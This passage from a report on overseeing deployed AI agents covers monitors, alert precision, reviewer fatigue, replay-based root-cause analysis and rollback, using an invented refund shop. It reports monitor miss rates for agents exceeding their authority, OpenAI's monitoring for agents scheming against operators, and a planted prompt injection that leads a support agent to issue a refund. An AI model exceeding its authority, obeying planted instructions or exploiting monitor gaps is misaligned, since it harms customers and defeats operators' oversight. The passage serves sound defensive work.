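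*Later analysis* examines the log while the agent works or after it has finished. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial service that processes OpenTelemetry logs and traces separately from the agent, so it adds no delay. Small statistical models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer assesses those sessions and explains its verdict in plain language, and the last layer examines individual tool calls and their inputs. The service looks for problems such as tool misuse, excessive use of privileges and endless loops, and sends its findings to Google's security dashboard, where staff can investigate them.

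Google calls the service "near real-time" but doesn't specify the delay. An agent that doesn't wait can finish a nine-second deletion before an alert arrives. The service requires logs that include prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. For now, the service works only with agents built and hosted on Google's software, and customers have to request access.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to review each tool call before it runs and look for destructive actions such as mass file deletion, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that in Anthropic's own measurements, the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of actions in real use and missed 17% of actions in which the agent had gone further than it should. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace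 careful human review where the stakes are high.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test with much less favourable results. Its 128 scenarios varied how much an action could affect and how risky its surroundings were. The check let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and stopped 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). These scenarios were built to be difficult, so the 81% doesn't predict the rate in ordinary work. But the gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason for a company to test a holding check on its own agent's tasks before relying on it.

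The two methods combine well. The refund agent can look up orders and read the policy while a judge reads along, because neither step changes anything. Only the payment needs to wait for the judge's verdict. If the judge starts early enough, the customer may notice no delay.

### Which actions to hold

An operator can't have a person approve everything an agent does, and most actions don't need approval. Human approval is best suited to actions that are irreversible, damaging if wrong, and rare.

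A rough calculation helps with the cost. Holding an action for review is worthwhile if

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, H is the harm that stopping it would prevent, and c is the cost of the review and the delay.

Suppose one large refund in 200 is wrong, by 150 dollars on average, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones. Each review then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × 150 dollars, or 60 cents, which is less than five minutes of an employee's time costs. The shop may still want a person to approve large refunds, because this also discourages fraud. Now suppose one database deletion in 1,000 is wrong, and a wrong one costs 500,000 dollars. At the same catch rate, each review saves 400 dollars on average, so holding the deletion for review is clearly worthwhile. These figures are invented, and p is usually the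 hardest to estimate, but H often differs so much between actions that a rough guess at p is enough.

Rarity matters because each held action uses up some of the reviewers' time and attention. It also tends to keep the total delay small. For the refund shop, the result might look like this:

| Action | How often | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Thousands of times a day | Nothing to undo | Log it and analyse it later |
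| Refund up to 200 dollars | Hundreds of times a day | Sometimes, by asking for the money back | Written check before payment |
| Refund above 200 dollars | A few times a day | Sometimes | Written check, then a person |
| Delete a customer's account | A few times a month | No | A person, then a waiting period |

The waiting period in the last row works differently, by lengthening the time to harm instead of shortening the delays. Railway adopted one after the PocketOS incident. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May that deletions by programs now wait 48 hours too. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been quick enough, and so would a monitor that ran once a day.

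Waiting periods suit deletions better than payments or messages. A customer who is owed 39 dollars will not want to wait two days, and nobody can delay a reply in a live conversation for long. A delay helps only if someone checks the log before the waiting period ends.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. The prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved it automatically about 90% of the time. Anything sensitive went to a person. A busy coding agent could still produce many requests for review, because about one action in ten was not approved automatically.

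### How few steps there may be

Even a failure that develops over several steps may develop over only a few. Of the 771 failed runs in AFTraj-2K, the public collection on which Dubey's running sum did badly, 61% ended within three steps of where the trouble began. Only 53 runs (7%) continued for nine steps or more. Dubey found that the running sum caught about half of those 53, but none of the failures that ended within three steps.

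The number of steps left after a fault also explains why the monitor seemed worse on one model than on another. Dubey gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model the same long research tasks with the same planted faults. The monitor caught 38% of Gemini's failures and 57% of Qwen's, but the Gemini runs had a median of four steps left after the fault, while the Qwen runs had eight. When Dubey compared failures with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen. An operator can easily mistake a lack of time for a fault in the monitor or a peculiarity of the model.

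The monitor has to wait for evidence, which the agent produces only by taking more steps. Faster computing doesn't solve this delay, because Dubey's software already prepares and scores a step in about a millisecond, while a model takes seconds to write one.

The number of steps left in a run is also only a rough guide to the time left before harm occurs. The refund agent does its damage when it pays, but it may then spend two more steps on a message to the customer. Most benchmarks would count an alarm during those steps as early, although the money would already be gone. Harm can also come after the run ends. If a coding agent leaves a mistake in its code, the mistake harms nobody until someone puts the code into use, perhaps a week later.

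### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose that a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and that 500 of those runs fail. Suppose also that the company's judge flags 54.8% of failed runs and 5.2% of healthy ones, the rates that Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash on labelled prompts from agent runs. Applying these rates to whole runs is a simplification.

The judge flags 0.548 × 500 = 274 failed runs and misses the other 226. It also flags 0.052 × 99,500 = 5,174 healthy runs. Only 274 of the 5,448 alerts are therefore correct, a share (called *precision*) of 5%. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the company needs 454 hours of work a day, or 57 people working eight hours each.

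Even a false alarm rate of 5.2% produces many false alerts because healthy runs outnumber failures by 199 to 1. The table shows what happens if the company improves only one of the two rates.

| Judge | Failures flagged | Healthy runs flagged | Precision | Review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 54.8%, false alarms 5.2% | 274 | 5,174 | 5% | 454 hours |
| Detection 100%, false alarms 5.2% | 500 | 5,174 | 9% | 473 hours |
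| Detection 54.8%, false alarms 0.1% | 274 | about 100 | 73% | 31 hours |

In a large, mostly healthy system, catching every error hardly improves a monitor's precision, but lowering its false alarm rate can greatly reduce the number of false alerts people have to review. An operator choosing a monitor for such a system should therefore look at the false alarm rate first.

If half of the 100,000 runs had failed, the same judge would have had a precision of 91%. Many test collections contain about as many failed runs as healthy ones, or more, so the precision reported in a research paper can be a very misleading guide to what an operator will see.

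The rates are also uncertain, because Dubey measured them on only 161 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 2.0% to 13%, which would mean about 2,000 to 13,000 false alerts a day at the hypothetical company.

False alerts also delay the review of true ones. Suppose the company has ten reviewers instead of 57. They can handle 960 alerts a day, so about 4,500 remain unread after the first day, and the backlog grows by the same number each day. If they work through alerts in order, the review delay rises without limit, and the total delay can reach weeks even if the monitor's scoring delay is one second. They could read the newest or most serious alerts first, but would then never read most of the others.

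### No false alarms in 63 runs

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to prove. The 63 healthy runs that Dubey's written checks passed are far too few. If a check wrongly flags a share p of healthy runs, the chance that it flags none of n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 4.8% and n = 63, this chance is about 5%. A check that flags nearly one healthy run in 20 could therefore pass the test by chance. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, in which the 95% upper limit for the true rate is roughly 3/n after no events in n trials. For 63 runs, the limit is 3/63, or 4.8%. At the hypothetical company, a rate that high would produce about 4,700 false alerts a day.

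Dubey's check on the form of tool results has much better evidence behind it. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 0.16%, or about 160 false alerts a day. An operator needs about 3,000 healthy runs without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%.

The rule also applies to missed failures. The judge in Dubey's test caught all 21 cases of drift from the goal, but it might still miss about one in seven. Both calculations assume that the test runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work, so three thousand runs of the same easy refund would establish very little about a difficult one.

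### Salesforce and OpenAI

Two large companies have reported how many alerts their monitors produce in live use. Both numbers are low enough for people to handle, but neither company reports how many failures its monitor misses.

Salesforce's customers build their own agents on its Agentforce platform. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, by two Salesforce security data scientists (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), describes a monitor that reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. The monitor looks for abuse, such as someone using an agent to extract data, and not for mistakes like a wrong refund. It never reads the prompts, because they belong to Salesforce's customers.

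According to a detailed summary of the talk, also called *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the monitor keeps baselines for each user, agent and customer organisation, and scores how far a session departs from all three. It tracks, for example, how often an agent queries the database, what share of the data it reads, and whether it reads fields that agents rarely touch. A session that is unusual on all three baselines is much less likely to be due to chance than one that is unusual on only one. An agent's behaviour varies less than a person's, so the agent baseline removes many false alarms that a user baseline alone would raise.

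The team also tried scoring the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. It dropped the score because the agents write the queries themselves, so complexity mostly reflected the agent's design. New agents cause many false alarms for about their first 14 days, and the speakers advised security teams to plan for this so that analysts don't lose trust in the monitor.

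Fewer than 30 alerts from 1.8 million prompts is about one in 60,000, far below the 0.1% in the table even if every alert were false. But the speakers recommended tuning a monitor until it produces the number of alerts the team wants, and a high enough threshold can bring any monitor down to 30 a day. The figure is therefore good evidence that the workload is manageable, but it doesn't measure the detection rate.

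The system works in daily batches, and an alert arrives 12 to 24 hours after the event. That may be soon enough to stop someone who extracts a little data every day for a month, but it would be too late to stop a single large theft, and the alert would serve only as evidence. At the time of the talk, Salesforce planned to score sessions while they run and to stop the most extreme ones automatically, but only after testing the system against simulated attacks.

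OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each finished session, including the agent's reasoning text and tool calls. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end, and people review the suspicious cases. The judge has far more information than Salesforce's monitor, but reading every session with a strong model also costs far more.

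In five months, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, roughly seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the agents. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as an agent scheming against its operators. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual local set-ups.

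The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, and others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees probably report the most noticeable incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in everyday use. The absence of top-level alerts in tens of millions of runs is therefore weaker evidence than the number of runs might suggest. The rule of three would give a tiny upper limit on the rate of such alerts, but not on the rate of incidents that the judge fails to recognise.

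The thirty minutes start when the session ends, so the delay after a harmful action can be much longer. If an agent works for six hours and does something harmful in the first hour, the alert may arrive more than five hours later. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and perhaps eventually check actions before they happen.

### How well people review alerts

Reviewers get tired, trust the software too much and often look at the wrong evidence. In the calculations so far, we assumed that a reviewer needs five minutes and then gets the answer right.

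Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test reported by Hyrax, a website for developers, in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as the session went on.

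Anthropic made the classifier and used these results to justify turning it on by default, so independent tests would be useful. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Even the 17% at the start is very low, which suggests many people never read such requests closely.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. That is plausible, though people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Either way, people probably think more about a single request that describes the whole task than about the latest in a long series of requests.

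*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes two other problems. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with a verdict if they see it before forming their own. Salesforce has a second agent write a plain explanation of each alert. This should save analysts time, but an analyst who reads the explanation first may never consider another one. For the alerts that matter most, it may be better to show the evidence before the verdict.

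Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a tiring reviewer, not from a study of real people. In an invented example, ten dangerous actions occur in a day. One filter sends the reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the attentive reviewer catches 90% of those, or about seven. A more cautious filter sends 500 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, so it looks better when judged alone, but the exhausted reviewer catches only half of them, or five.

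The damage may go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition *oversight saturation* and warns that it can begin well before any failure gets through. People who only ever approve an agent's work may also gradually lose the skill to judge it.

More effort from reviewers doesn't necessarily help if it produces the wrong evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

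*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

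A refund alert can be more specific than a general display because the shop knows which facts decide the case. An alert about the 84-dollar payment should show the amount paid next to the price of the returned item. A reviewer who sees "paid 84, item price 48" can spot the error in a few seconds, but one who gets the whole trace may approve the refund after reading a polite conversation and seeing that the payment succeeded. The shop should also test reviewers by mixing a few known errors into the queue, using copies of old cases that can't trigger a real payment. If staff catch 18 of 20 in the morning but only 9 of 20 in the late afternoon, the shop needs to send them fewer alerts or shorten their shifts.

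## Tracing a failure to its cause

An alert shows that a run went wrong, but often not why. In another invented case, a customer in France returns a coat that cost 120 dollars. The shop refunds foreign customers in their own currency at the day's exchange rate. On 9 November the rate is 0.90 euros per dollar, so the shop owes the customer 108 euros, but the agent pays 96 euros.

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
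|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the order | Coat, 120 dollars |
| 2 | Fetched the refund policy | Convert at the day's rate |
| 3 | Fetched the exchange rate | 0.80, dated 19 October |
| 4 | Fetched the returns note | Coat back, good condition |
| 5 | Calculated the refund | 96 euros |
| 6 | Looked for earlier refunds | None |
| 7 | Checked the refund limit | Within the limit |
| 8 | Fetched the payment method | Card, valid |
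| 9 | Requested the payment | 96 euros, accepted |
| 10 | Wrote to the customer | "96 euros are on their way" |

### Symptom, first wrong step and fault

The *symptom* is where the failure becomes visible, here the payment at step nine. A check that recomputed the amount from the tool results would have passed it, because 120 × 0.80 is 96. The shop finds out only when the customer complains.

The *first wrong step* is step three, where the outdated rate entered the run. The calculation at step five is correct for the rate the agent had.

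The *fault* is whatever made step three go wrong, and it may lie outside the run altogether.

| Where the fault is | What might have happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions say to use the rate saved last month | The stored version of the prompt |
| Tool | The rate tool saves a copy and has stopped refreshing it | Every agent that uses the tool gets 0.80 |
| Data | The bank's feed delivered an old rate | The feed itself contains 0.80 |
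| Permission | The agent's access to live rates expired, so the tool fell back on a saved one | A refused request in the rate service's log |
| Model | The model asked for the rate on the wrong date | The date in the tool call's inputs |

The step that does the damage is easy to mistake for the cause of a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the payment tool and writes a polite confirmation. The payment call only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

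### Changing one thing and replaying the run

An engineer can test a suspected cause in five stages.

1. **Reconstruct the run.** The engineer puts the run's records in order and follows the wrong amount back through them. The 96 is 120 × 0.80, and 0.80 first appears in the reply at step three.
2. **Find the first departure.** The engineer reads forward from the start and compares each step with what should have happened, given what the agent knew at the time.
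3. **Form a hypothesis that could prove false.** For example, if the tool had returned the current rate at step three, the agent would have paid 108 euros.
4. **Change only that.** The engineer restores the run as it stood before step four, with the current rate in place of the old one.
5. **Replay several times.** The agent continues from there, perhaps ten times, with a simulated payment tool. The engineer also runs ten *controls*, which restart at the same point with the old rate, and compares the success rates.

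Shah's software can also resample a decision from the same model, force a different action, edit the agent's context to test the prompt, or switch to another model from a chosen step to test the original model. Resampling the agent's decisions would not help much with the coat, because the tool would keep returning the old rate.

Replay depends on recorded tool results. If the engineer reruns the whole case a week later with live tools, the rate tool may have refreshed its copy. The agent then pays the right amount, and the engineer may credit a change to the prompt that had no effect. The rerun could also pay the customer again. The software in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) feeds the recorded model and tool results back to the agent up to the changed step, then lets it continue live. From that point the agent may make calls that have no recorded result, so the engineer needs a test copy of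 the tools. *DoVer* (2025) tests suspected causes in teams of agents by changing a message or plan and rerunning what follows. It reports that changing existing systems to save points from which a run can restart took considerable engineering effort.

A replay can succeed even if the engineer has corrected a step that came after the first wrong one. Changing the payment at step nine to 108 euros would also fix the run every time, but the rate tool would still return 0.80 for the next customer. The engineer should therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction fixes the run, and then find out why that step went wrong.

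Two steps can also cause a failure jointly. The reply at step three included its date, so the agent could have noticed at step five that the rate was three weeks old. Correcting the rate rescues the run, and so does making the agent check the date. The shop therefore has two things to fix, and each looks fully responsible for the failure. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over the possible combinations of other steps. In a constructed case where failure required two steps to go wrong, the method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. Shah has checked this only on small artificial examples with known causes.

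### Why one replay proves little

A model can give different answers to the same input. Setting its temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, because a provider's computers may round numbers differently depending on which other requests they are processing. A failed run may therefore succeed when repeated, even though nobody fixed anything.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often failed runs succeed when replayed without a fix. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer and collected 62 failed runs, choosing failures that the agents tended to repeat. They restarted each run at a random step with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An engineer who made an irrelevant change and replayed once would therefore have had a better than one in four chance of seeing the run succeed. At that rate, five successes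 in five replays would happen by luck only 0.2% of the time (0.277⁵).

The chance of an unaided recovery also depends on the step, so a control has to restart at the same step as the changed run. In one of the 62 runs, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Canale and Soulis asked 13 AI models to propose one corrected action each, and replayed each proposal five times. Three of the results were:

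| Change | Successes with the change | Successes in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up one of the orders at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund amount at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If rewriting the email had made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 2% of the time. For the order lookup the figure is 8%, so an engineer would want more replays before relying on that result. Changing the refund apparently made things worse, which the engineer could not have known without the control.

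Five replays would probably be enough for the coat, because the agent has almost no way to get 108 euros from a rate of 0.80.

### Automated attribution

Finding the step that caused a failure is slow by hand. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts identify the decisive error and the agent responsible in each of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. This took the experts 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

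The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could do the same on this collection, called Who&When. It named the right agent in 53.5% of runs when it read the whole run at once. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of runs, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Both GPT-4o figures are averages over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the task. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

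Methods from 2026 give the model more structure to work with. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has a model write checks for the run based on the tool definitions, any written policy and the earlier steps. For example, if an agent says a shop has 11 kinds of T-shirt, a check recounts them in the tool's reply. Software lists the violations with the evidence for each, and a judge uses the list to identify the first failure the agent never recovered from. The judge also assigns that failure one of nine causes, such as a misread tool result or an invented fact.

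Other methods focus on how errors spread. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) have a model first describe how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps. The model then picks out suspicious steps and labels whether each later one builds on an earlier error, corrects it, ignores it or introduces a new one. It discards errors that never reached the final answer and judges whether correcting each remaining one would have made the run succeed. It doesn't replay the run to check, so its diagnosis is still a hypothesis.

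Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, address what they call *downstream contamination*, in which later steps look worse than the original mistake. A wrong input may look plausible, for example, while the error messages and retries that follow are conspicuous. Their method, SOAP, runs an open-weight model over the log and scores each step from the model's internal activations. It then passes part of each score back:

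new score = own score + γ × weighted average of later steps' scores

The weights depend on how much the model attends to the earlier step when it processes the later one. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the later step's suspicion score passes back to the earlier step. In the coat example, a high score at step nine would raise the scores of steps three and five.

| Method and model | Test runs | Exact step found |
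|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Who&When, short runs | 15% to 26% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Who&When, long runs | 7% to 9% |
| FALAT, best of three models | Who&When, short runs | 46.0% |
| FALAT, best of three models | Who&When, long runs | 29.1% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Half of the short runs | 47.6% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Half of the long runs | 34.5% |
| AgentRx, GPT-5 | Retail customer service | 42.7% |
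| AgentRx, GPT-5 | Web and file tasks | 36.4% |
| AgentRx, GPT-5 | Cloud service incidents | 82.5% |

SOAP's lead over FALAT on the long runs means little, since its test had only 29 of them.

### Where the higher scores come from

Better structure accounts for part of the improvement, because accuracy also rises when the model and the data stay the same. With GPT-5.4-Mini, Rafi and colleagues' method found the step that caused the failure in 42.0% of short runs and 22.2% of long ones, while an older structured method found it in 27.0% and 13.8%. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran GPT-4o on short runs, it scored 20.6% reading step by step and 38.6% when one part of the system proposed a diagnosis and another verified it. The checks in AgentRx raised GPT-5's score on the retail runs from 29.9% to 42.7%, although that is only about five more of the 39 runs. They also raised the cost per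 run from about 5 cents to 18 cents with the cheaper way of writing the checks.

The choice of model matters too. FALAT scored between 38.0% and 46.0% on short runs across three models. On the same short runs, with only a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 21.9%.

The highest figure in the table, however, mostly reflects easy data. Without any of AgentRx's checks, GPT-5 already found the faulty step in 80.2% of the cloud incidents, where the median run has three steps. On the web and file tasks, where the median is 33 steps, it found 32.6%. Some datasets are even easier. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a set of planted errors where no reasoning text follows the faulty step, so always picking the last step with reasoning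 is right 99.7% of the time. Before buying an attribution tool, an operator should ask how well these simple rules do on the same test.

Labels are also an imperfect standard. Barke and colleagues found a Who&When run in which the agents recovered from the error the experts had marked and failed later for another reason. Canale and Soulis avoid labels by scoring each diagnosis on whether it repairs the run. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over the control, but no difference between any two of the 13 models was statistically reliable. Five of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run went wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing runs.

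A model that can explain a failure afterwards may not be able to prevent it. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs in progress and replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures after the run ended, but 30.6 when it intervened during the run. It often intervened early by making the agent read another document, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well at both tasks.

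Even a weak attribution tool can save time. On the long Who&When runs, FALAT came within five steps of the step that caused the failure about half the time, depending on the model, so an engineer would have a short stretch of the log to read first. Zhang and colleagues found that although their methods were wrong about many individual runs, they correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the long runs.

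### Faults that pass between agents

Suppose the shop divides the work between an agent that calculates refunds and another that pays them. The first sends the message "refund 96 euros, order 7031", and the second pays 96 euros. The paying agent did what it should, and its log contains neither the exchange rate nor the date, so an engineer who has only that log can't find the error.

The fault may also lie in the hand-over between agents. If the first agent sends "120 dollars, rate 0.80" and the second takes the rate as dollars per euro, it divides instead of multiplying and pays 150 euros. Each agent's work looks consistent on its own. Wang, Sun and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should examine hand-overs and chains of dependency as well as single agents and steps. They also point out that an error can change form as it spreads, so a wrong assumption may become a plan, then a message,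 then a tool call. Most current methods identify where an error started but don't explain these changes.

Teams of agents also make more errors to sort through. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 runs by one team, which recovered from many of them. Their method for tracing failures sometimes mistook a later failure for the cause. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it. A safety filter blocked a much later step, and the method's judge blamed the filter rather than the earlier mistake.

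*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the type of error before the agent responsible. For each known type, it asks a model whether the whole run supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that some agent made that error. The model names the agent only if the run supports the claim. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised F1 for recognising the type of error from 15% to 25% on one benchmark, and the gain was clearest for errors visible only across several agents. F1 for identifying both the right error and the right agent was only 12%, even after training. These scores don't measure whether the method finds the step where the error occurred, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

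Replay is often more informative here. The engineer can correct the message between the two agents and rerun only the steps after it. If the second agent then pays the right amount every time, the error came from the first agent or from the format of the message. If it still pays the wrong amount, there is also an error on the second agent's side.

### A fault on the provider's side

An agent sometimes gets worse even though the operator has changed nothing and the tools returned the right data. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude models in August and September 2025.

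- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the systems distributed traffic on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.
- On 25 August, a wrong setting made some servers produce very unlikely tokens. A few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
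- In the same week, new code for selecting tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. The model sometimes lost its most probable next token as a result.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, while others noticed nothing. A follow-up message tended to go to the same server as the one before, so some people got bad answers repeatedly. Users' complaints seemed to contradict each other and pointed to no single cause.

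Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test. The results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Growing complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August, but its engineers did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

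The compiler bug was especially hard to trace. Engineers had noticed the missing token in December 2024 and added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding a deeper bug. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

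On 12 September, Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident notice, that it had identified the causes. The full explanation followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

A shop that used Sonnet 4 could have learned some of this earlier from its own logs. If the prompt, tools and agent version were the same before and after 25 August, a rise in failed checks would have suggested a change elsewhere. The shop could have dated the second fault almost to the day by searching replies to English-speaking customers for Thai or Chinese characters. Failures concentrated in a few conversations would have suggested the routing fault more strongly than a general decline. The model name in the log probably wouldn't have helped, because the shop was still requesting Sonnet 4.

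The routing fault would have been almost impossible to see in its first weeks. Suppose the shop handled 500 cases a day with one request each, that 5% normally failed, and that a misrouted request failed 20% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, expected failures would have risen from 25 a day to 25.6, well within the ordinary variation of about five a day. If a whole day had been as bad as the worst hour, the shop would have expected 37 failures, enough to justify a closer look.

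For a closer look, the shop could have replayed 200 cases from July without changing anything, giving the model the same recorded inputs and tool results, and compared its success rate with July's. A clear drop would have been good evidence that the model service had changed, but it would not have shown whether the cause was the routing, the settings or the compiler. The shop could also have sent the same cases through Amazon Bedrock, another service that offers Claude, where misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and the unlikely-token fault did not occur.

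## Correcting the run, then the system

Tracing a failure to its cause can take days, but a run in progress needs a decision within seconds. So the shop has to correct many errors twice. During the run, software or a member of staff tries to correct this customer's refund, often knowing only which check failed. Later, an engineer who knows the cause changes the agent so that other customers don't get the same wrong amount.

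### Stopping, retrying and handing over

The simplest correction is to stop the run. When Dubey planted loops in five live runs, a rule against repetition ended each run at step 10. Such runs had continued to step 30 before Dubey added the rule. Stopping saves money and limits the damage, but it can leave a task half done. If software had stopped the scheduling agent just after it cancelled the old appointment, the patient would have had no appointment.

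A stopped run therefore usually needs a person to finish it. That person should receive the reason for the stop and a list of the actions the agent has already completed. An employee who sees only "refund run failed a check" may pay the customer a second time.

A *retry* repeats the failed action, which works well for temporary faults such as an overloaded payment server. But an action may have taken effect even when the agent gets an error message, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. Suppose the payment software refunds 48 dollars but its reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and retries, so the customer receives 96 dollars.

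The usual protection is a unique identifier for each intended payment, which the agent's software sends with every attempt. The payment software stores the identifier with the payment, and if the same identifier arrives again, it returns the earlier result without paying again. The payment company has to provide this feature, because the shop's log records only the shop's requests and the replies it received. If the feature is missing, the agent should check whether a refund already exists before it tries again.

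A *rollback* returns the run to an earlier saved step. The refund agent would keep the order record and policy it had already fetched, discard its wrong calculation, and continue from that step.

### Why a rollback does not recall a payment

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the agent's context and the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting off the later text, but it can roll back the outside world only partly, depending on what the agent did there.

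A rollback can make things worse if it restores the run but doesn't account for actions already taken outside it. Suppose the agent pays a customer 84 dollars and a check raises an alarm one step later. The software restores the run to the step before the payment, which removes the payment from the model's context. The agent then correctly calculates 48 dollars and pays that too, so the customer has received 132 dollars for an item that cost 48.

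*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, lists duplicated payments and messages among the typical failures after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews older systems that make guarantees about outside effects, and finds that each guarantee required more than a local log or saved state. The systems also needed mechanisms such as stored request identifiers or a defined way to reverse the action.

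A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. Database researchers developed the idea in the 1980s for long transactions, which they split into smaller ones, each with its own compensating action. Cancelling a flight compensates for booking it. A further payment of 12 euros compensates for paying the French customer 96 euros instead of 108. The compensating action for the 84-dollar refund is a request to return 36 dollars, which the customer may refuse.

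Compensation seldom restores the exact earlier state. The airline may keep a fee, or the customer may have already read the wrong message. The audit log should contain both the mistake and the correction, as a company's accounts would.

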